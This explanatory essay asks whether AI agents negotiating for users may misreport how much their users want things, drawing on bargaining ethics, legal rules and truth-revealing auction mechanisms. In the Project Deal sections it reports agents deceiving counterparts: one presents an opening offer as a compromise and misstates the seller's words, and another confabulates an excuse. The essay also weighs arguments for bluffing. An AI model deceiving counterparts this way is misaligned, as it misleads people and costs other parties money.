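# Should AI agents truthfully report preference intensity when negotiating for their principals?

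## What an agent reports when it says how much something matters

People have begun to let AI agents buy, sell, bid and vote for them. An AI agent here is a language model, or a program built around one, that acts for someone without asking permission at each step. Much of this work depends on preference intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. An agent that bargains over a price or casts votes has to convey something about the intensity of its user's preferences, and what it conveys affects what the user gets. Whether it may overstate or understate that intensity is partly a question for economists, who study when misstatement is advantageous, and partly an ethical question.

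The sale of a used bicycle shows the parts of the problem. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which the company let its Claude models act as agents and trade belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they would sell or buy and at what prices. The agents then negotiated with one another without consulting anyone. An employee called Rowan wanted a bike, and had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Rowan's agent said that it had up to $100 to spend and that a bike "would just turn everything around". An agent for Celine, a colleague, offered an old folding bike in need of repair for around $75. Rowan's agent pleaded that it didn't have much and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

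Rowan is the principal, or user, meaning the person an agent acts for. Celine and her agent are the counterparts. Suppose Celine's agent had asked outright what the bike was worth to Rowan. Defining a true answer takes some care, because the exchange suggests several conflicting ones. The $100 matches the budget that Anthropic gave every participant, so it may have little to do with this bike. The $55 was an opening offer. The line about turning everything around was part of a performance Rowan had ordered. The final price doesn't settle the question either, because in a parallel run, with a weaker model selling for Celine, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

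### Rankings and gaps

When Celine's agent suggested $65, Rowan's agent had three outcomes to compare: the bike at $55, the bike at $65, and no bike. Anyone who would pay more than $65 ranks them in that order. Economists call such a ranking an ordinal preference. It doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so two buyers can have the same ranking even if the bike matters much more to one of them. A buyer who needs the bike to get to work on Monday cares little about the $10 difference and a great deal about getting the bike. A buyer who would pay at most $66 finds the bike at $65 hardly better than no bike.

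The agent needs to know about the gaps because it must decide whether to take the bike at $65 or insist on $55 and risk Celine selling to someone else. A ranking isn't enough to make that choice. The usual way to measure intensity uses this kind of gamble. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A person compares getting their middle outcome for certain with a lottery between their best and worst outcomes. The measure is the chance of the best outcome at which they like both options equally.

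Suppose this chance is 3/4 for Rowan, and we assign "no bike" a utility of 0 and "bike at $55" a utility of 1. The lottery's expected utility (each outcome's utility times its probability, added up) is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so "bike at $65" also has a utility of 3/4. If Rowan values every dollar equally, these preferences imply that the bike is worth $95 to Rowan, because the gain is $30 at a price of $65 and $40 at $55, and 30/40 is 3/4. For the buyer with the $66 limit, the gains are $1 and $11, so "bike at $65" has a utility of 1/11. Rowan's agent should therefore hold out for $55 only if it thinks the chance of success is above 3/4, while the other buyer's agent should hold out if it thinks the chance is above 1/11.

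Numbers of this kind are cardinal utilities, which represent only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 (multiply by four and add one) describe Rowan exactly as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 do, because the middle outcome is still three quarters of the way up. An agent's claim that "the bike matters eight out of ten to my user" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody defines zero and ten. The claim "My user would turn down a coin-flip between $55 and nothing in order to have it at $65" needs no such definition, and it is true of Rowan and false of the other buyer.

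An agent that has to trade one matter off against another also needs more than a ranking. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method of training language models can always pick out the best model if it uses only data on which answer people preferred. Such data don't contain the sizes of the improvements. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on a single question, an improvement worth 100, while a rival is slightly better on two other questions, by 0.2 each. A count of wins favours the rival two to one. An agent that must give way on either the price or the delivery date has the same problem if it knows only that its user would like both to be better.

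### The forms a report takes

The simplest way to report intensity is as a money value. If Celine's bike is worth $95 to Rowan, Rowan would be equally content paying $95 for it or going without it. A reservation price is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. It often equals the money value, but not always. If another colleague is selling an equally good bike for $70, Celine's is still worth $95 to Rowan, but Rowan has no reason to pay her more than $70. An agent that says "we won't go above $70" would then be truthful about the reservation price without mentioning the value.

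Money values are fairly easy to collect. Whitfill and Slocum had five people judge more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and state how much they would pay to get the better answer in each pair. The labellers estimated that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply picking a winner, but they didn't actually pay anything. A bid in an auction is also a money value, but the bidder may have to pay it.

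When a deal covers several issues, the agent reports a set of weights. A tenant's agent might put 50 on the rent, 30 on the moving date and 20 on the length of the lease. Each weight describes how much it matters to get the best available terms on that issue rather than the worst, so it depends on the range on offer. If every possible moving date falls in the same week, a weight of 30 on the date is probably too high, even if the tenant cares a lot about moving dates in general.

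Points and votes also let people express how much they care about each option when many of them decide together. Under score voting, each voter marks every option on a scale, such as 0 to 10, and giving one option a high mark doesn't limit the marks they can give the others. Under quadratic voting, casting *v* votes on an issue uses *v* squared units, so each additional vote uses more units than the last. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who casts four votes for one option, three against a second and one for a third, using 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 units.

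An agent can also report intensity in words. If it calls a term a "deal-breaker", it claims that the user would rather have no deal than accept that term, which is false if the user would accept it. "Urgent" is vaguer, though it implies that delay would hurt the user more than usual. The cowboy's tears are vaguer still, and it is hard to say what Celine's agent was supposed to conclude from them. An agent that offers $55 asserts nothing about value, but its counterpart will draw conclusions from the offer. A misreport is a stated intensity that differs from the true one, whether the agent states it in words or through a bid. Which misreports are lies, and which are bluffing or exaggeration, is a separate question.

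### Comparing one person with another

Two people haggling over a bike don't need to compare their feelings. A deal is possible if the most Rowan would pay is more than the least Celine would take. Comparison is unavoidable when a rule adds up several people's reports, for example to decide who gets the one free parking space, or when an agent argues that something matters more to its user than to the other side.

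Lotteries cannot show whether an outcome matters more to one person than to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank three outcomes the same way and both place the middle one 3/4 of the way from worst to best, but one regards the best outcome as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and their choices don't show how to convert one scale to the other. So an agent's claim that "this matters more to my user than to yours" has no settled meaning without a further assumption.

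In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's preferences would require an "outside thing" against which both could be measured. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out what would qualify. It must be a change that anyone can describe without mentioning preferences, such as adding *t* dollars to what each person holds, and it must raise everyone's utility by the same amount *t*. Money passes this test when utility is quasilinear, meaning that a person's utility is the value of their possessions plus the money they have, so an extra dollar always adds the same amount. Several different units can pass the test for the same group of people, and the choice among them can change which outcome has the highest total utility. One well-known method, relative utilitarianism, treats the difference in utility between the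 worst and best outcomes as equal for everyone. Caradonna and Raines show that it differs from the utilitarian sum proposed by the economist John Harsanyi only in the choice of unit. They don't claim that a shared unit captures what people actually feel. Choosing a unit is therefore at least partly a decision about how much each person's gains and losses should count.

A rule that compares how much people want something by what they would pay favours richer people. Tokarski (2024), in *Equitable screening*, gives the example of early vaccination, for which a poor person with a serious illness may offer less than a healthy rich person. Making people queue shifts the result towards poorer people, because the rich tend to lose more by waiting.

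In *Redistribution through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) trace the problem to the standard model of auctions, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everybody. They relax this assumption by adding a number, *m*, which is greater than 1 if money is worth more to sellers than to buyers. A buyer who values an object at *v* and pays a price *p* gains *v* − *p*, as usual. A seller gains *mp* − *v*, and so will accept any price above *v*/*m*. If *m* is 2, a seller who values a bike at 60 on the common scale will sell it for a little over $30.

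That $30 is a truthful reservation price, but it poorly measures what the seller gives up. A more careful answer in dollars wouldn't help, because on this account a person's choices reveal only the ratio between the value of the object and the value of money, never the two separately. Policy analysts have the same problem when they add up the costs and benefits of a regulation, and some propose scaling up the dollar figures of poorer people. Acland and Greenberg call such corrections utility weights in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*. Hammitt (2026) points out that every method of estimating how much more a dollar matters to one person than to another needs strong assumptions, and concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgement. A poor user's agent cannot make the correction by itself, because if it bids twice what the bike is worth to its user in dollars,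 the user may have to pay that amount.

Equal budgets stop wealth from affecting the comparison. Quadratic voting began as a scheme in which people bought votes with real money. In 2017 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed giving every voter the same number of credits instead, and Georgescu and colleagues have since formalised that version for votes with several options. But with equal credits, a ballot can show only how a voter's concerns compare with each other. Someone who finds every item vital and someone who barely cares about any of them will fill it in identically if their concerns are in the same proportions.

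*Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) shows that redesigning the ballot would not remove this loss. Suppose two families apply for housing. One values a flat in the north of the city at 9 and one in the south at 3, while the other values them at 3 and 1. The first family's need is three times as great, but both place three quarters of their total value on the north, so they rank every possible offer in the same way. If some answer on the application form brought a better offer, both families would give it. Without payments, no rule under which applicants do best by telling the truth can distinguish between them.

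A rule can sometimes exploit a correlation with need. Tokarski cites evidence that lower-income applicants for affordable housing are less choosy. If so, a faster queue for people willing to take any suitable flat would reach more of those in need. Organisers can also use outside information, as Feeding America does when it gives the food banks in its network different budgets for bidding on donations. Neither method relies on applicants to say how great their need is.

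Both assumptions can appear in one dataset. Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers for dollar amounts and assume quasilinear utility so that the amounts are meaningful. They then divide each labeller's figures by the spread of that labeller's answers, so someone who names large amounts counts about as much as someone who names small ones, much as they would with equal budgets. This is reasonable for estimating what a single developer wants, but it would be a substantial choice if the labellers were rival claimants.

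The true answer to how much a user cares about something depends on the unit the agent is asked to report in. If the agent is asked for a dollar amount, the true answer is what the user would give up, however badly off the user is. If a form asks the agent to divide 100 points by importance, the true answer matches how important each item is to the user relative to the others. A user may fairly complain that the unit puts people like them at a disadvantage, but a flaw in the rule does not make a different number true.

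The question Celine's agent asked now has a definite answer, or at least Rowan's agent may have a definite belief about it. Suppose that after an interview of less than ten minutes, Rowan's agent believes, perhaps mistakenly, that the bike is worth $95 to Rowan and that no other bike is for sale. It could tell Celine's agent that $70 is the limit, or it could enter $70 in a mechanism, a fixed rule that turns the parties' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. The general question is whether an agent may tell the counterpart or a mechanism something other than what it believes about the intensity of its user's preference.

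## Lying, exaggerating, bluffing and staying silent

If Rowan's agent believes Rowan would pay up to $95 for the bike but says the limit is $70, its statement is false. Whether it is also a lie depends on the definition. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) defines lying as asserting something you believe to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage someone else. The $70 claim fits that definition if an agent's attempt to get a lower price counts as an intention.

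The agent could also try to lower the price without saying anything false. The table lists six things it might say or do about the same bike. Here, Celine's side "may rely on" something if they could fairly complain on finding out that it was wrong.

| Act | What Rowan's agent says or does | What it asserts | What Celine's side may rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of a limit | "Rowan can't go above $70." | That Rowan would not pay $71 | Disputed |
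| Vague exaggeration | "Paying $75 would really hurt." | That $75 is a strain, to no stated degree | Very little |
| True but misleading statement | "I'm still going through the other listings." | That it is still looking | The literal claim, and arguably the hint that there are other bikes |
| Refusal to answer | "I'd rather not say what Rowan would pay." | Nothing about value | Nothing about value |
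| Aggressive opening offer | "Would Celine take $30?" | Nothing about value | That Rowan will pay $30 if Celine agrees |
| Bid below true value | Enters $70 in a sealed-bid auction | Nothing about value, unless the form asks for it | That Rowan will pay $70 |

An offer of $30 commits Rowan to paying $30. Celine may infer that Rowan doesn't want the bike much, but the offer is only weak evidence of that because buyers commonly open low. Bids work similarly in an auction where the winner pays what they bid. The bike is worth $95 to Rowan, so a bid of $70 misreports the intensity of Rowan's preference, but the agent has made no false claim. But if the form asks for "the most you would pay", $70 is a false answer to a direct question, much like the spoken limit.

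Rowan's agent can refuse to answer without giving Celine's agent a false belief. But refusing protects Rowan only if the agent does it consistently. If it states low limits but refuses to state high ones, Celine's agent can infer from a refusal that the limit is high.

Researchers call it paltering when someone uses a truthful statement to create a false impression. Suppose Rowan's agent truthfully says it is still going through the other listings, but none of them is for a bike. Celine's agent will probably conclude that Rowan has alternatives. Sherwood accepts that paltering can do as much damage as lying, and leaves it aside only to keep the argument to one clearly identifiable act.

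"Paying $75 would really hurt" is an exaggeration if Rowan would barely notice the money. The claim would be hard to prove false because it doesn't specify how much pain he means. For the same reason, a sensible seller won't lower the price much in response.

### Is a bluff about price a lie?

People disagree most about the false limit, because so many regard it as normal. Sherwood cites a 2002 study in which Vincent-Wayne Mitchell and Joseph Chan asked British consumers about fifty kinds of questionable behaviour. The consumers thought it less wrong to lie about one's finances when negotiating for a car than to tell a waiter that perfectly good soup tastes funny.

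The best-known defence is Albert Carr's essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, which the Harvard Business Review published in 1968. Carr used "bluffing" broadly, to cover "conscious misstatements, concealment of pertinent facts, or exaggeration" (quoted by the consultancy Vested). *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* (Lee, 2006) collects extracts that include his central claims. Carr wrote that business has "the impersonal character of a game" and follows the ethics of a game rather than those of religion. He argued that deception should not lower our opinion of business, since it doesn't lower our opinion of poker. He also thought that executives who never bluffed would be at a heavy disadvantage. This defence covers far more than reservation prices, and could perhaps allow Rowan's agent to invent a rival seller if the law permitted it.

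The philosopher Thomas Carson defends a narrower claim in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), that bluffing about a price in a negotiation typically isn't lying. Carson considers a homeowner who would accept $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price, and admits that this is a lie by standard definitions. But people who make a statement normally warrant that it is true, which roughly means that they invite the listener to take their word for it, and Carson suggests that both sides in a negotiation consent to giving up that warranty. On this account, the seller isn't lying to the buyer for much the same reason that an actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage isn't lying to the audience.

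Sherwood objects that such an agreement would make bluffing pointless. If both sides had really agreed to it, saying so aloud should change nothing. But if Rowan's agent told Celine's, "Rowan can't go above $70, although this may or may not be true," Celine's agent would have no reason to lower the price. Bluffers hope that the other side will believe them, at least a little, so they can't also assume that it has agreed to ignore what they say.

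*Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (Strudler, 2023) shows why this objection goes too far, using a parlour game called Liar, Liar. Players score points by getting one another to believe false stories about their lives. All the players agree to hear lies, but they can still be fooled because they don't know which stories are false. People could agree to bluffing about prices in the same way.

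Strudler doubts that negotiators consent to being deceived. If you accept a lift from someone who sometimes drives drunk, you have agreed to the lift, but you can still complain if the driver is drunk and crashes. Similarly, a person may haggle with a car dealer because there is no other practical way to buy the car, and still hate being lied to. Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries*, a 1999 book about lawyers, politicians and others whose jobs set them against someone, also distinguishes expecting deception from consenting to it. Applbaum concludes more generally that institutions and the roles they create "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions". If that is right, an agent can't justify a bluff merely by pointing out that it is a negotiator.

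Strudler therefore replaces consent with assumption of risk. In Strudler's view, people assume a risk if they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and it is fair to impose it on them. Strudler imagines Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that he doesn't consent to any lies. The other players bluff him anyway. Paolo never consented, but he knew what would happen, and it would be unfair to make everyone else change their game for him.

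Strudler thinks it is usually fair to expose buyers and sellers to the risk of being bluffed, because bluffing helps both sides with a shared problem. Each needs some idea of the other's limit to know whether a deal is possible, but whoever reveals a limit first invites the other side to push the price all the way to it. Bluffing lets each side hint at its limit while protecting itself.

Strudler describes a taxi driver in Madrid who looked at about ten boxes outside a hotel and declared that there were far too many to carry. The driver expected some bargaining, but Strudler, who had expected to pay extra, took this literally, gave up and rented a car. The driver left cursing. Strudler argues that the lie conveyed something true, namely that the trip would be expensive. But the lie also lost them a deal that both apparently wanted, because Strudler believed it. The driver could have said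 that so many boxes would cost a lot more. Rowan's agent can likewise keep a limit secret by declining to state it and making offers instead, so the need for secrecy doesn't establish a need to lie.

Carson has also defended some bluffing as self-defence. On this principle, negotiators may misstate their position only if the other side is clearly doing the same and is likely to harm them by it. Sherwood replies that a lie can hardly harm someone who has seen through it. Carson answers that even a failed lie can unsettle people and make them show what they want, though he concedes that the principle seldom justifies lying. Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton propose a looser version, which weakens or removes the duty to be honest wherever the two sides have no basis for trust. Strudler objected in 1995 that this seems to permit doing anything to an opponent. Carson's stricter version wouldn't allow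 Rowan's agent to bluff, because Celine's agent said that its price was open to discussion and gave no sign of bluffing.

### When the other side doesn't know the convention

Suppose Celine is selling her first bike and writes her own messages. She asks whether $70 is really the most Rowan would pay, Rowan's agent says yes, and she lowers her price because she believes it. Carson uses the similar case of a naive adolescent buying a used car to show that not everyone who negotiates endorses the practice of misstating limits, and adds that he doesn't consent to it either. Strudler's defence also fails here, since someone who doesn't know about the risk can't knowingly take it. Strudler accepts that an experienced negotiator who bluffs a naive one risks wronging them. *The Moral Poker Face* criticises László Mérő's defence of everyday bluffing on the same grounds, because poker players know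 that bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday situations often don't have that knowledge.

Sherwood grants that almost everyone knows the convention in a few places, such as tourist bazaars, and that choosing to shop there might count as grudging consent. But this depends on shoppers being able to do without what they buy. Someone looking for a home or a manager whose job includes negotiating can't walk away so easily.

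An AI agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with a practised haggler or a trusting teenager. If it bluffs everyone, some people will believe it. Consent is even harder to establish when both sides use agents. Sherwood points out that a poker game mostly affects the people at the table, whereas business deals affect outsiders who never agreed to anything. In Project Deal, even Rowan and Celine didn't negotiate for themselves. Celine's agent presumably knew that buyers understate their limits, since Anthropic trained it on a great deal of human writing. But any money it lost to a bluff would have been Celine's, and an agent's knowledge of the risk doesn't obviously mean that its user has accepted it.

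### What lawyers may say

Lawyers also negotiate for other people, and American legal ethics addresses bluffing explicitly. The American Bar Association writes model rules, which states adopt with or without changes. Washington State's version of Rule 4.1, set out in Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Comment 2 largely exempts bluffing because certain statements in negotiation "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact", including estimates of the price or value of what is for sale and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement.

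A lawyer who said "Rowan won't pay more than $70" would therefore not ordinarily break the rule, even if Rowan would pay $95. Hope Todd writes in a D.C. Bar column that the rule permits "a degree of guile". The exception is worded cautiously, though. Whether a statement counts as one of fact "can depend on the circumstances", and the exception rests on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", which makes it hard to apply to a listener who has never heard of them. Lawyers must still avoid criminal and tortious misrepresentation. A false limit is also still not honest, even though the rule does not ordinarily prohibit it.

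Parties often insist on $200 when they would take $150, which the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 06-439, as summarised by the lawyer Thomas Spahn, treats as "posturing" or "puffing". A lawyer may say that a client does not wish to settle for more than $50, but may not say that the client's board has formally disapproved any higher settlement unless it has. An employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when it will cost $20, and a litigator may not threaten to produce documents that don't exist. State bars have punished lawyers for lying about the limits of insurance coverage.

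All of these forbidden statements concern facts that don't depend on what the client wants. "Rowan won't go above $70" describes an intention, but "Rowan can't go above $70" may suggest that Rowan has only $70 to spend. The size of a budget is a fact, like the limit of an insurance policy. An agent that followed the lawyers' standard would therefore need to be careful with "can't", even though many people use "can't" and "won't" interchangeably when they haggle.

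The rule may treat a misleading truth more harshly than a false claim about one's limit. Under comment 1, a partly true but misleading statement can be a misrepresentation, and whether anyone else is selling a bike is a matter of fact. Herrick (2016) warns lawyers against tricking the other side into a wrong conclusion about a material fact to get a better settlement. Inventing a rival bike would be riskier still. Sherwood, drawing on Richard Shell's work, notes that a made-up claim of outside interest could count as fraud, although courts have very rarely found that it did. Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts, so silence is usually safe, but there are exceptions. For example, Herrick says a plaintiff's lawyer must disclose that the client has died.

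People don't reliably keep to this distinction when they negotiate. Sherwood describes a simulation by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 MBA students played a car manufacturer buying an aluminium hood. They knew the part would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract worth much less to the supplier. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract was likely to last, 55 per cent of them lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. Carson and Strudler defend only bluffs about bargaining positions, not lies like these. An agent that learned to negotiate by imitating those students would learn to lie about more than its user's limit.

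### The cowboy's hard-luck story

Rowan wanted an agent that would play a cowboy and make a "really dramatic" plea that he would be much happier if he could just get whatever he was negotiating for. Rowan's agent wrote an advert that called a bike "This Weary Cowboy's Last Hope" and added that a unicycle would do. The agent also told Celine's agent that it had walked the dusty trails for so long that its boots had holes in them.

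The boots were part of a performance. People in Anthropic's San Francisco office were unlikely to believe that a colleague was a destitute cowboy, and the agent included stage directions, such as wiping a tear from its eye. Sherwood's definition of lying excludes such light-hearted hyperbole. One of Sherwood's examples is a negotiator who says with a smile, "my children will not eat tonight unless you agree this deal".

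The line about the bike turning everything around is harder to classify because it is about how much the bike matters. Rowan had asked in advance for the agent to make that plea for any item, so it would presumably have said much the same about a lamp. The line therefore gave Celine's agent almost no evidence about how much Rowan wanted this bike. If Rowan wanted it only mildly, the line was an exaggeration. It wasn't a lie, because the agent didn't invite anyone to take its word for it.

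"I ain't got much" comes closer to a lie, since the agent used it to argue for a lower price. But the agent had already advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, which suggests it wasn't trying to make the seller think it was poor. The line would be harder to excuse if the agent had kept its budget private.

Two less colourful remarks are more suspect. Rowan's agent proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", but it had made no earlier offer in the exchange that Anthropic published. $55 is halfway between $75 and $35, and nobody had offered $35. Celine's agent then split the difference, so the figure affected the final price. Presenting an opening offer as a compromise was misleading, even if Celine's agent could have noticed. Rowan's agent also said that Celine's agent had mentioned problems with the tyres and the latch, but in the published exchange Celine's agent had said only that the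 bike needed "a little TLC". Anthropic may have shortened the conversation. If it didn't, Rowan's agent made a false statement about what the seller had said to justify paying less, and the accent doesn't excuse that.

The same plea could be a lie in another setting. Suppose an agent writes to a stranger, in plain English, "My user has had a terrible year, and a bike would turn everything around." If the year was fine and the stranger sells cheaply out of sympathy, the agent has deceived them. Neither Carson's defence nor Strudler's covers this deception, because the claim is about the user's life, not a price limit. A theatrical plea can also become a false claim when an agent relays it. If Celine's agent had told her that the buyer was short of money and badly needed transport, she would not have seen the stage directions that showed it was a joke.

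Another exchange in the trial shows that this can happen even when no one asks the agent to play a role. An agent for an employee called Alé was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, and explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic says the conversation contained confabulated details, and suspects Claude was playing the role of a human interacting online. The excuse was harmless, but the agent gave it in an ordinary tone, and the other side had no way to tell that it might be made up.

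## Payment rules that make the truth the best report

Suppose A, B and C have their agents arrange a meeting. A would rather meet in the morning than the afternoon, and values the difference at $60. B and C prefer the afternoon, and value the difference at $40 and $30. Each agent sends its figure to a scheduling program, which picks the time with the larger total. If all three agents report what they believe, the afternoon wins by $70 to $60.

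Nobody pays anything under this rule, so A's agent can get the morning by claiming 100. B's agent may expect that and claim 200, and A's agent may then claim 1,000. A higher claim costs nothing and sometimes changes the result, so each agent does best to claim the most the form allows. Once they all do, the totals show only how many people are on each side. The afternoon would win even if the morning were worth $500 to A.

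People have a similar incentive to exaggerate when they split a cost in fixed shares. Oettler's *Clarke Tax* gives the example of students sharing a flat who are deciding whether to buy a €600 television and divide the bill evenly. If they ask one another how much the television is worth to them, those who want it will name very high figures and those who don't will name very low ones.

If people must pay whatever they report, their agents have a reason to understate instead of exaggerate. B's agent might claim only $31, because that plus C's $30 is enough to beat A. If C's agent also cuts its figure, the morning wins, although the afternoon is worth more overall. This is a version of the free-rider problem, which economists long believed had no solution, according to *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991).

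### Charging each party for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism solves the problem by charging each person an amount that depends on their own figure only if that figure changes the outcome. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973.

Every agent first reports what each possible outcome is worth to its user. The mechanism then chooses the outcome with the largest total, which we can call *x\**. Finally, it charges each party for the loss that its report causes the others. To work out B's charge, for example, let *O*(*x*) be the total that everyone except B reports for outcome *x*, and let max *O* be the highest such total. Without B, the others would have had max *O*. With B, they have *O*(*x\**). So the formula is:

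payment = max *O* − *O*(*x\**)

Together, A and C report 60 for the morning and 30 for the afternoon. Without B, they would have had the morning, so B pays 60 − 30 = $30. By the same reasoning, C pays 60 − 40 = $20. A pays nothing because A's report didn't change the result. The table shows what happens if some agents misreport, with net gains based on the true values.

| What the agents report | Winner | Payments | Net gain to A, B and C |
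|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: 60, 40 and 30 | Afternoon, 70 to 60 | B $30, C $20 | 0, 10, 10 |
| A claims 100 | Morning, 100 to 70 | A $70 | −10, 0, 0 |
| B claims 20 | Morning, 60 to 50 | A $50 | 10, 0, 0 |
| B claims 200 | Afternoon, 230 to 60 | B $30 | 0, 10, 30 |
| B and C each claim 200 | Afternoon, 400 to 60 | None | 0, 40, 30 |

A's agent can still get the morning by claiming 100, but A then pays $70 for something worth $60. If B's agent claims 20 in the hope of a lower charge, B loses the afternoon and so misses a gain of $10.

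The general proof is short. Let *v*(*x*) be the user's true value for outcome *x*, and *r*(*x*) what the agent reports. The user's net gain is *v*(*x\**) minus the payment, which we can rearrange as:

net gain = [*v*(*x\**) + *O*(*x\**)] − max *O*

The agent can't affect max *O*, which depends only on what the others report, so the best outcome for the user is the one with the highest *v*(*x*) + *O*(*x*). The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest *r*(*x*) + *O*(*x*). If the agent reports the truth, *r* equals *v*, so the mechanism picks the outcome that is best for the user, and no other report can do better.

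The proof holds whatever the other agents report, so truth is always at least as good for the user as any alternative. This makes it a dominant strategy. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truth is a dominant strategy for everyone who takes part. Even then, some misreports don't leave the user worse off. For example, when only B's agent misreports, claiming 200, B pays the same $30 as before.

When only one item is for sale, VCG becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey described it in 1961. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, call that work the first serious attempt by an economist to analyse market rules in detail and design better ones, but say it was largely ignored for a decade.

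Suppose Celine had sold her bike this way, and it was worth $95 to Rowan. If the best rival bid is $80, Rowan's agent wins by bidding $95, and Rowan pays $80. A bid of $70 would have lost the bike. If the best rival bid is $60, Rowan pays $60 whether his agent bids $95 or $70. So shading can lose Rowan the bike but can't make it cheaper.

If the winner instead had to pay their own bid, a truthful bid of $95 could never gain Rowan anything, so the agent ought to bid less. In the textbook case of three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, each should bid two thirds of its value, or about $63 for Rowan.

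### The Clarke tax in early software agents

Ephrati and Rosenschein's 1991 paper applied VCG to software agents under the name "Clarke tax". Researchers at the time mostly expected programs to reach agreement by negotiating. Ephrati and Rosenschein argued that negotiation mainly serves to reveal preferences, so programs would need to negotiate less if a vote could reliably reveal those preferences.

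In their main example, three agents share a table of blocks and vote on which of six arrangements to aim for. Each agent must first decide how much each arrangement is worth to it. If the agents give full value to arrangements that meet their goal and nothing to the rest, one agent gets exactly what it wants and pays a tax of 3. If they instead value each arrangement at the full value minus the work still needed to reach their goal, the group chooses an arrangement that is one move away from everybody's goal, and nobody pays. The agents are truthful in both cases. The Clarke tax gives them a reason to report their valuations honestly, but it doesn't determine how they should value a compromise.

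The paper also warns against using the reports to decide who does the work afterwards. If whoever wanted an arrangement most had to move the most blocks, agents would have a reason to understate how much they want it, even though that rule may seem fair. The shares of work therefore have to be fixed in advance.

*A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) uses the tax to schedule meetings within an organisation. Employees receive convenience points and assign them to the available times. In one example, the first employee gives 5 points to the evening, the second gives 4 to midday, and the third gives 7 to the morning and 4 to midday. Midday wins with 8 points, against 7 for the morning and 5 for the evening.

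Without a tax, the third user can do better by pretending not to like midday at all. Midday then drops to 4 points and the morning wins. This time the user gains by understating a preference, which hides a compromise they would accept. The tax removes this advantage. If the third user tells the truth, they get a midday meeting worth 4 and pay 1, for a gain of 3. If they hide their second choice, they get a morning meeting worth 7 but pay 5, for a gain of 2.

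The system deducts the tax from each user's points, and nobody may assign more points to a time than they have. Users who are taxed therefore have less influence over later meetings. This avoids charging users money, but it also limits the preferences their agents can report. After this meeting the second user has 1 point left, and until the system issues more, their agent can't truthfully report a preference worth 4 points.

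Rosenschein and Zlotkin developed the broader idea in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* and in *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture by Rosenschein. They were concerned with machines built by different people for different purposes. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) write in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* that each builder is free to design a machine however they want, but the rules of the encounter will affect what they choose. A designer who can't make other people's agents honest may still be able to choose rules that reward honesty.

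### When the guarantee fails

VCG depends on payments and on the user valuing every dollar equally. Without payments, a truthful report is often not the best one. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is one that always follows the same person's wishes. An agent casting an ordinary vote among three options therefore can't assume that a truthful ballot serves its user best.

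The group also can't share out the money it collects, because an agent could then gain by exaggerating. Suppose A, B and C divide the $50 from the truthful case equally, and each gets $16.67. A's agent could then claim 69. The afternoon still wins, by 70 to 69, but B now pays $39 and C pays $29, and A's share rises to $22.67. Ephrati and Rosenschein propose giving the money to agents outside the vote. They add that the total tax usually shrinks as the group grows, because any one agent is less likely to change the result.

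In a sale between two people, VCG needs money from outside. Suppose Celine would accept $50 for her bike and Rowan would pay up to $95. Rowan pays $50, but Celine must receive $95 to have no reason to exaggerate her minimum price. Someone else has to provide the missing $45, which helps explain why people haggle over bikes instead.

VCG also assumes that each agent knows what the outcomes are worth to its user. If an agent is unsure and its user is risk-neutral, its best report is its average estimate. But better estimates take effort. Larson and Sandholm (2003) analyse second-price auctions in which bidders must spend computing time to learn their own values, so deciding what to compute becomes part of their strategy.

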